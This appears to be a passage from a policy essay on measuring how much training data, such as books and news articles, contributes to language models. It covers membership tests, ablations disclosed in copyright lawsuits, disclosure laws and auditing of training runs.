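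Membership tests check whether a text was in the training corpus. A model usually predicts text it has trained on a little better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the tests look for that difference. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because a large model sees most documents only once or a few times. Pooling many documents gives stronger evidence. If membership lowers the loss on a document by a tenth of a standard deviation, one document is useless as evidence, but the average over 1,600 documents shifts by four standard errors. Pooling also requires a comparison set of unseen documents of the same kind and date, which is hard to find, and access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide. Even a perfect membership test would show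 only that the developer used a text, not that using it made the model more accurate or safer.

### One book and a million books

The best-known measurement of a single source's value comes from the lawsuit thirteen authors brought against Meta. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls any one book's contribution to a model's performance "infinitesimally small and negligible". The researcher Nick Vincent quotes a *Vanity Fair* report that one of Meta's expert witnesses put a single book's effect on standard benchmarks at "less than 0.06%", a change "no different from noise".

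The expert is almost certainly right that nobody could detect the effect of one book this way. On MMLU, 0.06 points is about eight questions, while two models must differ by about 165 questions to be distinguished by their total scores. The figure is therefore a limit on what the test could detect, not an estimate of a book's effect. If each book added 0.06 points, a thousand books would add 60. Vincent notes that interpreting the figure would also require knowing the model's size, the length of training, the exact benchmark and the variation between runs.

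A source's marginal value is what a developer loses by removing only that source, and its aggregate value is what the developer loses by removing it along with all the others like it. For a corpus of one trillion tokens, made up of ten million books of 100,000 tokens each, the 2022 scaling law predicts that removing one book raises the loss by about 0.000000005, which no experiment could measure. Removing a million books raises it by about 0.005, which a careful experiment might measure. The marginal values of all ten million books add up to only 0.05, yet removing all the books leaves no model. These figures account only for the amount of text, and removing a million books would also remove subjects and styles that the rest of the corpus may lack.

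Removing one source at a time can understate the value of sources that repeat the same facts. If two sites both publish a drug's safe dose, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal value of zero, but removing both loses the fact. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by averaging a source's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the sources. Each site comes first in half of those orders and gets the credit when it does, so its share is one half. Computing this exactly is infeasible for millions of sources, but it can work for a few dozen groups, such as newspapers, medical sites and forums.

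Vincent argues that no technical method can choose the groups, because in a market or a lawsuit the right group size depends on how well the people who wrote the text can organise and bargain together. A figure for one book is relevant only if every author negotiates alone. He proposes measuring value for economic sectors, firms or interest groups. This also seems right for testing a claim that scraped data is necessary, since a developer never decides whether to scrape one page.

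### Measurements that came out in court

Internal documents show that Meta downloaded the pirate library LibGen in October 2022 to test whether the books improved its models, and planned to license them if they did. According to *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), employees meant to measure how performance changed with the amount of book data and "use that to decide which licenses to buy". An internal message about the December results, which concerned works such as LibGen's fiction, described the upside as "negligible" and the legal limitations as significant. Meta still decided to train on LibGen in spring 2023.

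Other ablations at Meta apparently showed more benefit from books. Business Insider's Barr and Dixit reported in April 2025 that adding LibGen books had raised scores on some question-answering benchmarks by several percent. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the data mixes and tests may have differed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) suggests another reason. It explains that books are valuable mainly because they are long and consistent, which helps a model work with large amounts of text at once. A benchmark of short questions would hardly measure that ability. Employees continued to describe books in chat messages as the best resource they could think of, but those messages don't measure how much books improved the models.

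According to the same documents, when Meta was considering paying one publisher for a licence, an engineer at the company compared the publisher's catalogue with LibGen and found about 90% of it there already. The licence would have added little new text, so Meta dropped the deal. By 2024 the company estimated that it had collected only 5% of the world's book content, and it planned to approach the publishers that had the most text it still lacked. The price a developer will pay for a source depends on what it already has, including what it took without paying, so a low offer is poor evidence that a kind of text contributes little.

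Meta also made the aggregate argument. Its reply brief quotes a strategy document's claim that no reasonable licensing budget could buy the "tens of trillions of high quality tokens" an advanced model needs. Like Sag's argument about licensing, this claim concerns the cost and volume of text and does not address how much the text improves a model.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic* records that Anthropic ran its own tests of the effects of using more books, fewer books and different books. The judge concluded that the company could have trained its models without any books, but would have had to spend more on writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and computing. The order gives no scores that show how much money the books saved. Anthropic had also handed over a spreadsheet showing what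 went into its training mixes, but took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still disputing the matter when the judge ruled. He held such gaps in the record against the company.

In the cases against OpenAI, the parties have argued over whether the company can search its data. In July 2026, the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that the publishers cite an employee's testimony, largely redacted in public, as evidence that OpenAI could have produced the data all along. A lawyer for the *Daily News* accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years its "ability to search for Daily News content" in its training sets and output logs. OpenAI did not immediately comment, and has denied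 wrongdoing in the litigation.

Whether a developer can find a newspaper's articles in its corpus matters for testing as well as for copyright. Finding them lets the developer count them, remove them and retrain a small model without them. Otherwise, it has no basis for saying how much they contributed.

### What outsiders are entitled to see

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used, describe their own crawlers and list the domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10%. They give the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens.

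California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and how they further the system's intended purpose. Meta's statement that its data helps make its models "accurate, relevant and safe" appears under the heading "Intended purpose". Such a sentence may be all the law requires on this point, because developers have to provide a description, not a measurement.

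Another California proposal, AB 412, would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that no complete register of copyrighted works exists and that the cost would fall hardest on small developers. Meta similarly told the court that it was an "impossible task" to identify which texts are protected and by whom. This objection is strong against a duty to list everything in advance, but weaker against a duty to answer an owner who supplies the text, because the developer then only has to search for it.

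Developers have been voluntarily disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Fuller disclosure would let owners object, researchers look for contamination, and regulators check for personal data. But it can't establish that the data improved the model, because that requires comparing two models and a list of sources describes only one. The list also omits most of what determines the result. For example, C4 and DCLM-Baseline both come from Common Crawl, so a summary would give the same source for both, yet models trained on them scored far apart in the DataComp-LM experiments.

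### Proof of training data

If a developer publishes an ablation, outsiders have to trust that it trained the models on the corpora it says it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the text in the order the model saw it, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier picks some stretches of training at random, repeats each from one saved copy and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. It won't match exactly because hardware introduces small variations. A model is also briefly better at predicting text it has just seen, so the verifier can use this to check whether the recorded text was really used.

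Spot checks catch large lies much more easily than small ones. If a developer has misreported a fraction f of the stretches and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of hitting at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 50 checks, the chance of catching a false report is about 92% if the developer misreported 5% of the training run, but about 5% if it misreported 0.1%. The method is therefore better suited to confirming that a model was trained without web pages than to proving that one particular book was absent. The verifier also needs to see the data and the saved models, so a developer would probably agree to checks only by an auditor bound by confidentiality.

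### A test that a regulator could request

A regulator that has to judge whether scraped data is necessary could ask for the following:

1. Before training, the developer files its claim, the smallest difference that would matter and the list of tests.
2. It builds the usual, substitute and short corpora, records how many tokens each kind of source supplies, and removes test questions from all three by the same method.
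3. It trains models of at least three sizes, the largest with seven billion parameters or more, and repeats the smaller runs with at least three random seeds. It tunes the settings equally for each corpus.
4. An auditor repeats about 50 randomly chosen stretches of the training.
5. Every model gets the same post-training, and retrieval stays off during the tests of accuracy.
6. An outside laboratory supplies new factual questions, about 3,000 harmful requests and as many harmless ones that sound alarming. It runs them again after harmless fine-tuning.
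7. The developer reports every run, including failed ones, with results for each question, and states how it projects them to its full-sized model.
8. If the dispute is about personal data, it adds a fourth corpus containing the same web pages without the personal details.
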